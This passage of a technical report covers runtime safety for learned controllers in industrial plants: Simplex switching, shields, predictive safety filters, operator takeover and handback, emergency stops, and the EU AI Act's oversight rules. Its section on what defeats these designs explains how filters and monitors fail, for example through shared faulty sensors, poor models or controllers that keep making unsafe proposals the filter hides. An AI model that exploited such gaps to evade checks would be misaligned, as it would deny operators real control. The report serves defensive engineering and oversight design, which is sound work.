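The remaining mechanisms apply when the controller is already going wrong. Software continuously checks that the plant is within its limits. If the controller violates a limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes in the equipment. On-site rules are the backup, and operators' commands always take priority over the controller's.

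This failover starts after a violation, so it prevents damage only if the limit includes a safety margin. The confidence check can also fail, because it treats agreement between networks as confidence, and networks trained on the same records may all make the same mistake. Luo and colleagues' early networks predicted energy use well while ignoring the actions, and checking whether the networks agreed would probably not have revealed that.

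### Switching to a trusted controller

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the *Simplex architecture* as a software design for process control that was then about 20 years old. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, normally runs the plant. A decision module monitors the plant and, when necessary, switches to a simpler baseline controller while that controller can still keep the plant within its limits. Engineers verify the module and the baseline controller in advance, so safety does not depend on the advanced controller.

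*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it satisfies every limit, and *recoverable* if the baseline controller can also keep the plant safe from then on. A tank that is 88% full, with a limit of 90%, is in an admissible state, but the state isn't recoverable if the inlet valve is wide open and takes several minutes to close.

The decision module has to switch before the plant leaves the recoverable region. Because it checks only at intervals, it allows a margin equal to the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the interval. For example, the module switches at 82% if the tank is recoverable up to 84%, the level can rise by two percentage points a minute, and the module checks once a minute.

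Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that once the baseline controller takes over in the traditional design, it stays in control. In a chiller plant, one brief alarm could therefore end the energy savings until someone restored the learned controller. Their design adds a way to return control to the neural network and retrains the network to correct the behaviour that caused the switch.

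Many plants would struggle to verify the baseline controller, because their fallback is a long list of hand-written rules or a person. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace this verification. The general idea, described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), is that software repeatedly simulates what the baseline controller would do from the current state, and the plant can always return to the most recent path that was safe in simulation. This could work for written rules, but software can hardly simulate an operator who improvises.

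### Shields

A *shield* contains a precomputed list of the actions that are safe in each situation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while the inlet valve is open, and flows out at up to 1 litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

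The method treats the problem as a game in which, every second, the controller chooses the valve position and an imaginary opponent chooses the flows within their possible ranges. Software searches the game's 602 states for those from which the controller can avoid losing, whatever the opponent does. The shield then blocks any action that could lead out of those states. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add as much as 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield opens the valve until the level reaches 4 litres, which leaves enough for three seconds of outflow after the valve closes.

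The shield can give the controller a list of permitted actions, or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. The controller can also submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield carries out the first safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation under the assumed flows.

The calculation needs a simplified model with a finite number of states, so it is probably better suited to decisions such as starting or stopping a chiller than to choosing a dozen temperatures and flows at once.

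### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* does its planning while the plant runs. At each step it looks for the command closest to the controller's proposal that still leaves a safe way out. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, set this up as an optimisation problem, which in slightly simplified form is

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \lVert u_{\text{prop}}-u_0\rVert^2$$

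subject to

$$x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\qquad x_i\in X,\qquad u_i\in U,\qquad x_N\in S$$

for every step $i$ of the plan. Here $u_{\text{prop}}$ is the proposed command and $u_0$ is the one the filter sends to the equipment. The later commands $u_1$ to $u_{N-1}$ form a backup plan. The model $f$ predicts each state $x_{i+1}$ from the one before, starting from the plant's present state. $X$ contains the states within the plant's limits, and $U$ contains the commands that the equipment can carry out. The plan has to end in $S$, a set of states where a simple controller is known to keep the plant safe indefinitely.

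Suppose a tank is 80% full and must not exceed 90%. Its outlet is shut, and the learned controller proposes an inflow that would add 14 percentage points in the next step, taking the level to 94%. If the inlet valve can shut completely within one step, the smallest correction that keeps the level within the limit is to reduce the inflow to 10 percentage points.

Now suppose the valve closes slowly, so the inflow can fall by at most 6 points per step. The table shows what happens if the valve starts closing at this maximum rate after the first step.

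| Inflow in first step | Second step | Third step | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 8 | 2 | Overflows |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 94% |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 90% |

An inflow of 10 looks safe for one step but makes a violation unavoidable in the next. To stay within the limit, the first inflow $u_0$ has to satisfy

$$80+u_0+(u_0-6)\le 90$$

so it can be at most 8. The filter reduces 14 to 8, which is the smallest correction that leaves a safe backup plan. The set $S$ here contains the states in which the inflow is shut and the level is at most 90%.

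The filter carries out only the first command of the plan. At the next step it reads the level again and solves a new problem, so it can allow more inflow if someone has opened the outlet since then. If it finds no solution, it continues with the rest of the last successful plan, which here means an inflow of 2 and then none. Given the same proposal, Simplex would discard it and apply the baseline controller's command. If that command kept the valve shut, the tank would receive nothing, although 8 points of inflow were safe.

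Wabersich and Zeilinger note that the filter can also check commands from a person. If an operator took over the tank and asked for 14, the filter would reduce this to 8 as well. The filter could keep some clumsy overrides from breaking a limit, but it would not prevent those that only waste energy. An emergency stop would have to bypass the filter.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes a simpler relative called *model predictive shielding*, which simulates one fixed backup manoeuvre from the state that the proposed action would lead to, instead of searching for a backup plan. If the manoeuvre fails in simulation, the plant carries it out at once in place of the proposed action. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that methods of this kind judge the controller only by what the backup would do after the proposed action. Suppose the learned controller proposes an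 inflow of 10 and is going to open the outlet one step later, draining 5 points a step. The level would never exceed 90%. But if the backup manoeuvre only closes the inlet, the simulated level reaches 94% and the software rejects the proposal.

### Tests on simulated tanks and buildings

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, tested three filters on a simulated system of four water tanks. One was a conventional predictive filter that used a model of the tanks. The other two learned to correct commands by trial and error. The commands came from either a standard controller with added random noise or a crude program that applied the maximum input for half of each run.

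| Commands | Steps that broke a limit without a filter | With any of the filters |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly noisy | 2.35% | 0% |
| Moderately noisy | 41.02% | 0% |
| Very noisy | 49.14% | 0% |
| Maximum input for half the run | 93.63% | 0% |

The conventional filter generally changed the noisy commands less than the learned filters did. With moderate noise, its squared corrections added up to about 4 per run, compared with 15 and 38 for the learned ones. The researchers did not measure how these corrections would affect production. They report that the conventional filter needs about a hundred times as much computation as their preferred learned one, but its roughly 2.6 million operations per step would hardly matter in a plant where a decision is needed every five minutes.

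*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) measured energy and cost in a simulation of heating a bedroom in a Swiss research building. Each day, the grid operator could ask the building to keep its energy use within a budget for several hours. A filter divided the remaining budget by the remaining time and held the heating valve near that average, allowing more deviation early in the period and when the room was cold or electricity was cheap. The controller met every request with the filter but missed some without it. The table shows the results for one month.

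| | Hand-written rules | Learned controller | Learned controller with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort (kelvin-hours) | 97.1 | 100.6 | 103.6 |
| Energy (kWh) | 134.6 | 63.7 | 69.0 |
| Cost (Swiss francs) | 40.75 | 18.07 | 19.42 |

The filter guaranteed only the energy budget. It raised energy use by 8%, cost by 7% and discomfort, measured in kelvin-hours (degrees outside the comfort range multiplied by hours), by 3%. The filtered controller still cost less than half as much to run as the rules. Engineers who add a filter for one limit therefore need to check how it affects the others.

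Some corrections leave small violations. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a power-network controller whose commands passed through a final correction step. The largest remaining voltage violation was about 1% of the nominal voltage, and the review concludes that such a step needs a further fallback before it counts as a hard guarantee. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, correcting the actions of a data-centre controller that had first learned by imitation led to far fewer temperature violations than reward penalties did, while still saving substantial power.

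### Side effects on control and learning

A filter changes the controller's actions, as an operator's override does, and can cause some of the same problems. One is *chattering*, in which commands swing back and forth near a limit. A filter that minimises only the next correction tends to act only when the plant is close to the limit, and then to correct sharply. Once the plant moves away, the filter lets the controller push it back towards the limit. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives chattering as one reason to prefer Simplex.

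But Simplex can also chatter if it returns control to the learned controller too soon. Suppose the tank's outlet drains 5 points per step and the inlet valve can now shut at once. The learned controller always commands an inflow of 14, and the baseline controller always shuts the valve. The level starts at 80% and goes to 89, 84, 79 and 88, while the inflow jumps repeatedly between 14 and 0. A minimum waiting time before each handback, as in the switching theory described earlier, would make the jumps less frequent.

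The filter in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) minimises its corrections over several future steps, so it intervenes earlier and more gently. In tests on a small drone, this reduced chattering by more than a factor of four. The benefit may differ for valves and pumps, which respond more slowly, but frequent reversals wear them out too.

Filters can also make it harder for a controller to learn. In the tank example, proposals of 9, 14 and 20 all become 8. They lead to the same level and reward, so the controller can't learn that 9 was nearly right and 20 was far off. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A common remedy is to make the penalty for replaced actions proportional to the size of the correction. At one unit per point, the penalties for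 the three proposals are 1, 6 and 12, so the controller can learn to propose lower values. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier tests in which controllers with proportional penalties often did better than those with a fixed penalty or none.

Designers can treat the filter as part of the plant during training, or build it into the controller's own network so that the learning algorithm accounts for each correction directly. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more harm when the filter was inside the network, but that with suitable additions to the training, this approach matched or outperformed the first in a range of tests.

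Training with the filter in place has other advantages. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports that controllers trained this way learned from fewer samples, broke no limits during training, and performed better with less chattering afterwards. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that, in theory, an ideal filter does not reduce the controller's final performance. Such a filter intervenes only when an action would take the plant out of the largest region where it can remain safe. Real filters use approximate models and extra margins, so they also block some actions that would have been safe.

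A controller trained with a safety filter may come to depend on it. If an unsafe proposal gets the reward earned by its safe replacement, training doesn't discourage the controller from making such proposals. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that even if unsafe proposals are penalized, the trained controller may still make some, so the filter has to stay in place after training.

This dependence is easy to miss. If the filter corrects 1% of commands before a retraining and 20% afterwards, the plant may have no violations in either period. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026), a study of building heating and cooling, therefore recommends counting violations before and after the filter's corrections and testing the controller with its protection switched off. The log of proposed and executed actions described earlier is enough for the count, but engineers should run the unprotected test only in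 a simulator. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) similarly proposes that every new policy for a data centre pass a test on a *digital twin*, a simulation of the site, before it controls the real equipment.

### What defeats these designs

All these methods rely on predictions, so a small error near a limit can push the plant past it. In the tank example, the filter allows an inflow of 8 and expects the level to reach 88%. The valve cannot reduce the next inflow below 2, so if the level reaches 89% instead, it will then rise to 91% whatever the filter does. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that small errors like this can leave a filter with no solution. They add a second calculation that always has a solution, because it allows the plant to cross the limit temporarily and then guides it back.

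A margin makes such a situation less likely. If the inflow can exceed its command by one point per step while the valve is open, the filter has to plan for at most 88% after two steps, which reduces the largest safe inflow from 8 to 7. Larger margins protect against larger errors but restrict the controller more.

A filter with a poor model can be worse than no filter. In another of Yin and colleagues' simulations, a controller moved a cart while balancing a pole on it. The conventional filter used a simplified linear model. In one test, the controller broke a limit in 23% of steps on its own and in 68% with the filter. When the researchers added more noise, the filter found no solution. Yin and colleagues blame its short planning horizon, which let it satisfy the limits temporarily while moving towards states it couldn't recover from. The simplified model probably contributed, since the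 filter did well on the tanks.

A faulty sensor affects both the controller and its protection if they use the same readings. Suppose the tank's sensor shows 80% when the true level is 84%. The filter still allows an inflow of 8 and then 2, so the level rises to 94% while the screen shows 90%. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicating a system doesn't protect it from faults the copies share, and recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor.

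The same applies to checking an action twice, as Google does. Suppose each check misses 1 in 100 unsafe actions. If the misses are independent, both checks miss the same unsafe action 1 time in 10,000. If half of each check's misses come from a shared faulty sensor, this happens about 1 time in 200. A separate safety system helps most if it has its own sensors.

A filter can enforce only the limits that someone has specified. If Alshiekh and colleagues had left out the rule that the valve must stay put for three seconds, their shield would have let the controller open and close the valve every second. The tank would never have overflowed, but the valve would have worn out sooner. An experienced operator would probably avoid this without being told. Automatic checks therefore don't remove the need for a person who can stop the controller.

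The fallback can also deteriorate. Bloor and colleagues note that PID loops often need retuning, and a fallback that rarely runs may go years without it. Equipment changes too. If the tank's valve becomes sticky and can reduce the inflow by only 4 points per step, the backup plan of 8, 2 and 0 becomes 8, 4 and 0, and the level reaches 92%. Software can detect this early by comparing the valve's actual closing speed with the speed in the model whenever the valve moves.

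Running the fallback regularly tests it more completely. Luo's trials ran the hand-written rules every other day, so engineers would have had a good chance of noticing if the rules had stopped working well. Engineers get no such warning if a plant leaves its learned controller in charge for years. If the fallback uses 10% more energy, running it for one day a month raises total energy use by only about 0.3%.

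## Procedures for taking over and handing back control

Even with automatic checks in place, people still have to intervene at times. How they do it affects how much a mistaken intervention costs.

### Changing limits and targets

An operator who disagrees with what a learned controller is doing can often change one of its limits or targets and leave it running. The controller then replans from the plant's current state, so the work it has already done isn't wasted. In the chilled-water example, the operator could cap the tank at the 30 units already in it. The plant would then use 73.4 kWh in total, compared with 95 kWh if the operator stopped the controller and the plant switched to rules that ignore the tank.

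A controller can replan only if it takes the limit into account when it chooses its actions. Luo and colleagues' controller discarded forbidden actions at every step, so a new limit could take effect within five minutes and without retraining. Other learned controllers use a single network to convert readings directly into commands. Software can cut off such a network's commands at the new limit, but the network still chooses them as if there were no limit. To respond properly, the network must receive the limit as an input and have been trained with varying limits.

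The best evidence for this kind of intervention comes from retail. Merchants raised profits in one experiment by changing the forecast behind a stock decision, but lowered them in another by replacing the decision itself. No published experiment appears to compare the two methods in an industrial plant. Some electricity grid operators already work with whole plans. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that offers control-room staff several plans for relieving an overloaded line. Staff who dislike one plan can pick another, and they keep full control.

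Limits can do harm too, because operators tend to tighten them and forget them. An expiry time would help, so that a limit set for one difficult night lapses in the morning unless someone renews it. The screen could also show what each limit costs. The controller can calculate this by planning twice:

$$\text{price of a limit}=\hat C_{\text{with limit}}-\hat C_{\text{without limit}}$$

where $\hat C$ is the predicted cost of the best plan. In the earlier example of the distillation column, the narrowed steam range would show a price of $60 an hour as soon as the feed changed. A limit that protects people or equipment should have neither a price nor an expiry time, since the price leaves out the danger that the limit guards against.

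Lindfors, the network manager ETN interviewed, would start an AI system within narrow limits and widen them as it proves reliable. He also wants the system to present a plan for undoing each change before it makes the change. Operators could do the same for their own adjustments by recording the old value and when to restore it.

### Showing what the controller expects

An operator who sees only a controller's move can't easily tell whether the move is faulty or just unfamiliar. Ranjan and Kaisare write in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control* that a predictive controller's moves can be correct but counterintuitive, or completely wrong after a failure.

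Poor displays make such moves harder to judge. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) studied operators of predictive controllers and found that tables of numbers spread over several pages were poorly suited to monitoring the controller or diagnosing problems. They designed graphical displays to replace the tables. Ranjan and Kaisare's more recent testbed still lists the controller's actions in a table.

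An operator can judge a controller's move by checking its forecast against the result. Suppose a controller raises a chiller's setpoint to 47°F and predicts that the supply water will be at 45°F in fifteen minutes, and its past forecasts have typically been off by 0.3°F. If the water reaches 45.2°F, the move was probably sound, even if it looked odd. If it reaches 46.5°F, the error is five times the usual size, and the operator has good reason to suspect a fault.

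The operator also needs to know what an interruption would cost. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, model a takeover as lasting a fixed number of steps $h$ and carrying a fixed charge $c$. Written for a plant, this gives

$$\text{cost of interrupting}=\hat C_{\text{person for }h\text{ steps, then controller}}+c-\hat C_{\text{controller throughout}}$$

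If the plant would use 380 kWh under the controller and 388 kWh with an hour of manual control, and the disturbance counts as another 4 kWh, the total penalty for interrupting the controller is 12 kWh. A negative total would mean that the operator's intervention was better than leaving the controller running.

This figure is harder to trust than the temperature forecast. Operators can soon check a prediction about the action the controller takes, but they never find out what the alternative would have done. Networks that ignore the actions, as Luo and colleagues' early ones did, would predict the same energy use with and without an interruption, so the display would show only the fixed charge.

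### Tests of forecasts and explanations

Lau, Bernard and colleagues (1988) gave operators of a small research reactor at MIT graphical predictions to help them control its power by hand, and reported that the predictions helped. However, the operators were not judging whether to interrupt a controller.

Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, tested alarm forecasts on a simulated distillation unit. Sixty-one chemical engineering students diagnosed faults with and without a display of alarms that were about to sound. The display gave an average of 28 seconds' notice, and the students reached a diagnosis in 124 seconds instead of 144. Their accuracy, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.65 with the forecasts and 0.70 without, a difference that chance could explain.

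The forecasts may have affected strong and weak participants differently, which the average does not show. The best third scored 0.94 with or without the forecasts, while the weakest third scored 0.46 without them and 0.29 with them. This weakest third also opened fewer displays of individual readings when they had the forecasts, so they may have settled on an answer too early. The group had only 20 people, so the result needs repeating.

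Menkes and colleagues came closer to testing overrides. They built a simulated car that drove well in three lanes of a motorway and badly in the leftmost one. They showed 160 people five recorded drives, then asked them to choose which of two paused scenes called for a takeover. To select the recordings, they trained a program on candidate sets and scored each set by how well the program could then predict the car's actions elsewhere:

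$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(a_i\mid s_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the car's action in situation $s_i$ and $P$ is the probability that the program gave it. People who saw a high-scoring set chose better than those who saw a low-scoring one (p = 0.02). The experiment had no group without recordings, so it shows that good examples beat poor ones, not that examples beat none. A pilot study also found that people gave too much weight to recordings that contained a crash.

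Explaining an AI's advice doesn't always change people's decisions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested explanations of AI advice on nurses' rosters and found that people liked them but accepted about as much advice as before, with no more confidence. They looked more at the explanation and less at the roster. In a control room, this would mean operators reading the controller's reasons instead of checking the plant. Drawing the forecast on the same chart as the live reading might prevent that, because operators would see both together.

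*Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) argues that facility managers need explanations because they will disable a system they don't trust. That is a plausible reason to provide explanations, but the tests give only weak evidence that they improve overrides.

### A full stop and a planned return

When a controller coordinates several machines, an operator who overrides one setpoint at a time can cause it to counteract each change. Suppose three chillers with equal flows are each set to 45°F, so the water they supply averages 45. An operator sets the first to 42. To keep the average at 45, the controller raises the other two to 46.5. The operator sees those values and sets the second to 42 as well, so the controller raises the third to 51. The average supply temperature is still 45, but the chillers now run very unevenly. Control Station describes a similar problem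 in conventional plants, where operators steady one loop without realising that they may be upsetting another.

If the operator no longer trusts the controller as a whole, it is safer to stop it completely and let a tested fallback run all three chillers. If only one chiller is faulty, the operator can instead mark that chiller as unavailable, and the controller can replan around it.

After a full stop, a minimum holding time prevents rapid switching between the two systems. The extra energy used during that time can be small. At the first of Luo and colleagues' sites, the rules used 100 units of energy an hour and the learned controller 91, so half an hour under the rules would use about 4.5 extra units. Half an hour is more demanding on a column where the fallback is a person working two valves, so engineers might choose a shorter time there.

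Conditions for handback can address the other harms that follow a takeover. For a chiller plant, they might be:

| Condition before handback | Harm it reduces |
|---|---|
| The fallback has run for at least 30 minutes | Rapid switching |
| Someone has dealt with the reason for the stop | The same intervention an hour later |
| The controller has received the real readings and commands throughout | Out-of-date memory |
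| The readings are steady and inside the limits | A start from an unfamiliar state |
| The controller's proposals have looked reasonable for two steps in a row | A sudden or faulty first move |

The last condition requires the controller to keep proposing actions that nobody carries out. These proposals can differ from the fallback's commands, because the savings come from acting differently, but the software should move between the two gradually.

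*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) tested conditions of this kind on a two-armed robot. Its software compares the camera images and the controller's proposed movements with recordings of successful runs. It calls the operator when either comparison scores among the worst 5% for those runs twice in a row. The controller takes over again only after its proposed movements score outside the worst 30% twice in a row. Because of the gap between the two thresholds, a small change in the score after a handback doesn't immediately trigger another call to the operator.

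In one test, Tang and Zhi moved a box by 5 centimetres so that their robot failed to grasp its lid. In all ten of these runs, the software called the operator and returned control correctly. It interrupted none of ten normal runs. An older method, which they adapted to the same robot, used a single threshold for calling the operator and returning control. It interrupted nine of the ten normal runs, and it could call the operator again immediately after handing back control. With only ten normal runs, the software's true false-alarm rate could still be about one in four.

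### Software that decides when to ask for help

AutoIntervene also affected how well the controller learned. Tang and Zhi retrained the controller on the operator's corrections and then tested it without help on seven tasks. With AutoIntervene, average success rose from 30.9% to 80.0% after two rounds. When the operator decided when to take over and hand back, average success reached only 68.6%, although the operator spent more time in control, 180 seconds per task compared with 123. They suggest that people kept control for too long, which filled the training data with situations the robot could already handle. Manual switching did slightly better on two tasks.

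Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, replace most of the human help with software. A scheduler chooses among three ways of running a robot arm: the learned controller, a routine that steers the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration, and a program that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects. Each choice lasts for several steps, and the scheduler learns from

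$$R=\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j r_{t+j}-c_{\text{help}}-c_{\text{time}}\min\left(\frac{k}{K},1\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of steps used, $c_{\text{help}}$ is a charge for either kind of assistance (zero for the learned controller), and the last term discourages long turns. $K$ is the length at which that charge stops growing.

A scheduler that relies on help early in training might never detect that the learned controller has improved. Lin and colleagues therefore make the controller work alone at intervals. If it keeps making progress along the demonstrated path, they lengthen the next unassisted periods. On one task, the learned controller's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

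Across five tasks, the trained controllers succeeded in 89.67% of attempts, compared with 83.67% for the best alternatives. People controlled the robot for only 0.77% of the training steps, but it received assistance for 56.04% of them, almost all of it automated. The method therefore saves human effort more than it reduces intervention. It also depends on good assistance, since the final success rate fell to zero on both tasks where the researchers left out the planning program.

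Both systems are far from plant use. The researchers tested them only on robot arms, in tasks that the robot could fail and restart. AutoIntervene calls for help when it detects unfamiliar behaviour, which would be awkward in a plant where the controller saves energy by doing what operators never did. At Yokkaichi, coordinated movements of two valves might have triggered it constantly. UniIntervene++ suits plants somewhat better, because many already have hand-written rules that could provide the automated help. But letting the controller work alone as a test would be acceptable only well inside the plant's limits.

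Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, propose a system for process control rooms that could suggest when the operator should let the software handle part of a recovery. Using data from the simulated formaldehyde plant described earlier, it would predict from alarms, readings and the operator's actions whether the operator is about to fail. A wrong prediction could lead an operator to give up control when the plant most needs a person, so such a system would need its own test for false alarms.

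### Recording interventions and judging them

To judge whether an intervention was wise, engineers need a log of the proposed and executed actions, and they also need to know who intervened, when, what the forecast was and what the operator was worried about. The operator could record the reasons afterwards using a short list and a free-text box, which would take seconds to fill in.

Control Station proposes counting interventions, which can help engineers find loops that need attention. The company also wants plants to treat a fall in the count as a key measure of success, but if managers reward a low count, operators may not intervene when a controller is failing.

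Engineers could judge individual interventions by replaying them in a simulator. They would load the plant's state at the moment of the takeover and run the simulation twice with the same weather and demand, once with the operator's recorded actions and once with the controller left in control. The difference between the two results would be the estimated effect of the intervention.

Suppose the real plant used 412 kWh over four hours, and the simulator gives 405 kWh for the operator's actions and 380 kWh for the controller's. The difference between the two simulations suggests that the intervention increased energy use by about 25 kWh. Subtracting 380 from the real figure would give 32 kWh, but 7 kWh of that is simulator error. Comparing 412 with 405 also checks the simulator's accuracy. If the simulator had missed the real result by 60 kWh, an estimated effect of 25 kWh would be unreliable.

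The replay misses whatever the simulator doesn't contain. If the operator stepped in because a pump sounded damaged, a simulation with an undamaged pump will make the intervention look pointless. The recorded reason lets engineers repeat the simulation with a damaged pump. If intervening uses an extra 25 kWh when the pump is undamaged but saves 475 kWh when it is damaged, it saves energy on average whenever the chance of damage exceeds 25/(25 + 475), or 5%. An operator who stepped in at a 20% chance made a good decision even if the pump turned out to be undamaged.

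A reliable average requires replaying many interventions. If the effects have a standard deviation of 40 kWh, engineers need about 60 interventions to estimate the mean to within 10 kWh.

Engineers could also randomise the test suggested earlier, in which operators judge a mix of sound and faulty actions in a simulator. They would take situations from the log and add a fault to a random half of them. They would also choose at random which operators see the controller's forecast, to find out whether it helps them tell sound actions from faulty ones. Ranjan and Kaisare's testbed would suit this test because it records every keystroke and mouse movement. Operators may change their behaviour as they see more of the controller, so the test should run over many sessions. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers how to design such experiments.

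### Emergency stops and adjustments

All these procedures could delay a necessary stop. An operator may wait too long while a vessel overheats if they see that stopping will waste 12 kWh, that the controller can't return for half an hour, and that someone will review the decision.

Emergency stops and adjustments should have separate controls. An emergency stop takes effect at once, whatever the forecast, and the operator never needs to give a reason. The holding time and the other conditions apply only to handing control back to the learned controller. Adjustments made to improve performance go through the forecast, the log and the review. UniIntervene++ has a similar division. Its scheduler learns when to use automated help, but a person can take over at any time, independently of the scheduler.

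The division is clear when a pipe bursts or when someone wants to save a little energy, but other cases are less clear. For example, the supply water may have warmed by a degree in ten minutes on a hot afternoon, and the controller may have just switched off a pump. Switching it off could be efficient, or it could be the result of a broken sensor. The operator would need another ten minutes to see whether the forecast is correct.

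Suppose that stopping a sound controller wastes 5 units of energy, and leaving a faulty one in charge does damage worth 200, which a stop would prevent. Stopping is better on average if the probability $p$ of a fault satisfies

$$200\,p>5\,(1-p)$$

which means a probability above about 2.4%. An operator who can't tell which case applies should therefore treat it as an emergency. The stop passes control to the written rules and leaves the chillers running, so a mistake costs little.

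The threshold for stopping the controller is higher where the fallback is worse. If a mistaken stop caused a loss of 50 units, perhaps because a person had to take over two valves on a disturbed column, the threshold would rise to 20%. Operators should remain just as free to stop the controller, but the better remedy is an automatic fallback that can hold the column steady while the operator investigates.

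Operators may also use the emergency stop to avoid the procedure for adjustments. If they stop the controller 20 times and one of those stops prevents the damage, the other 19 waste 95 units, which is still less than the one stop saves. With 60 stops for each real fault, the waste rises to 295 units and exceeds the saving. Making operators justify their stops would reduce the waste but bring back the delay. Engineers can instead find and fix whatever keeps alarming operators, such as a badly explained move or an unreliable sensor.

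Operators also have to feel free to stop the controller, and their phone calls at Yokkaichi suggest that they did not. Scheduled drills in which each operator stops the controller on the running plant would make operators less likely to ask permission, and would also test the fallback.

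## What law and safety standards require

From December 2027, EU law will require the makers of some AI systems to design them so that people can override and stop them. This requirement would probably not cover most of the learned controllers described so far, because they save energy or steady a process and leave protection to other equipment. Safety standards for industrial plants rely mainly on that equipment.

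### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires the provider of such a system, usually the company that develops it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, notice when something is wrong, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

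The people overseeing the system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button, or something similar, that halts it "in a safe state". These abilities must be appropriate and proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and how the company uses it.

The hardest part of stopping a learned controller in a plant is reaching a safe state. The controller at the butadiene column in Yokkaichi moves the valves itself, so stopping it would require handing control to an operator or an automatic fallback.

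Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action of a plant controller. It requires advance approval only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. For those systems, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

### Which plants the Act covers

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers AI systems that serve as *safety components* in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

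The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. Under the new wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system that only optimises performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger "health and safety". That last condition does not mention property, so it is unclear whether an optimiser that could wreck a compressor without hurting anyone is a safety component.

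The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the infrastructure entry more narrowly. To be high-risk under the draft, a system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and a member state must have formally identified the company using it as critical. A backup that could prevent the harm counts against the classification. The Commission wrote the draft before the Omnibus became law. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the final guidelines are due by the end of 2026 and will not be legally binding.

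The table applies these texts to four kinds of plant. The answers for water, power and data centres assume that the operator has critical status.

| Plant | Sector in Annex III? | Controller that only saves energy or improves output | Example of a system that would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water works | Yes | Not high-risk | Monitors pressure in the water network |
| Power grid | Yes | Not high-risk | Detects anomalies that affect grid stability or shutdown |
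| Data-centre cooling | Yes | Not high-risk | Controls the fire alarm |
| Chemical column | No | Probably not high-risk | Predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown |

At a water works, a controller that schedules pumps for cheap electricity is easy to classify, but one that doses chlorine is harder. Its failure could make people ill, which satisfies the Omnibus, but safe dosing protects the people who drink the water more than it protects the pipes. However, the draft guidelines count software that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water as high-risk, so a dosing controller probably would be too. A separate analyser that cuts off the chlorine at a fixed limit would weaken the case for classifying the controller as high-risk.

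The draft's examples for power grids are hard to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk, but software that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* web page repeats both examples. A tool like GridOptions, which offers plans to control-room staff, resembles the draft's exempt assistants. A learned controller that switched loads by itself to prevent a blackout would protect the grid much more directly.

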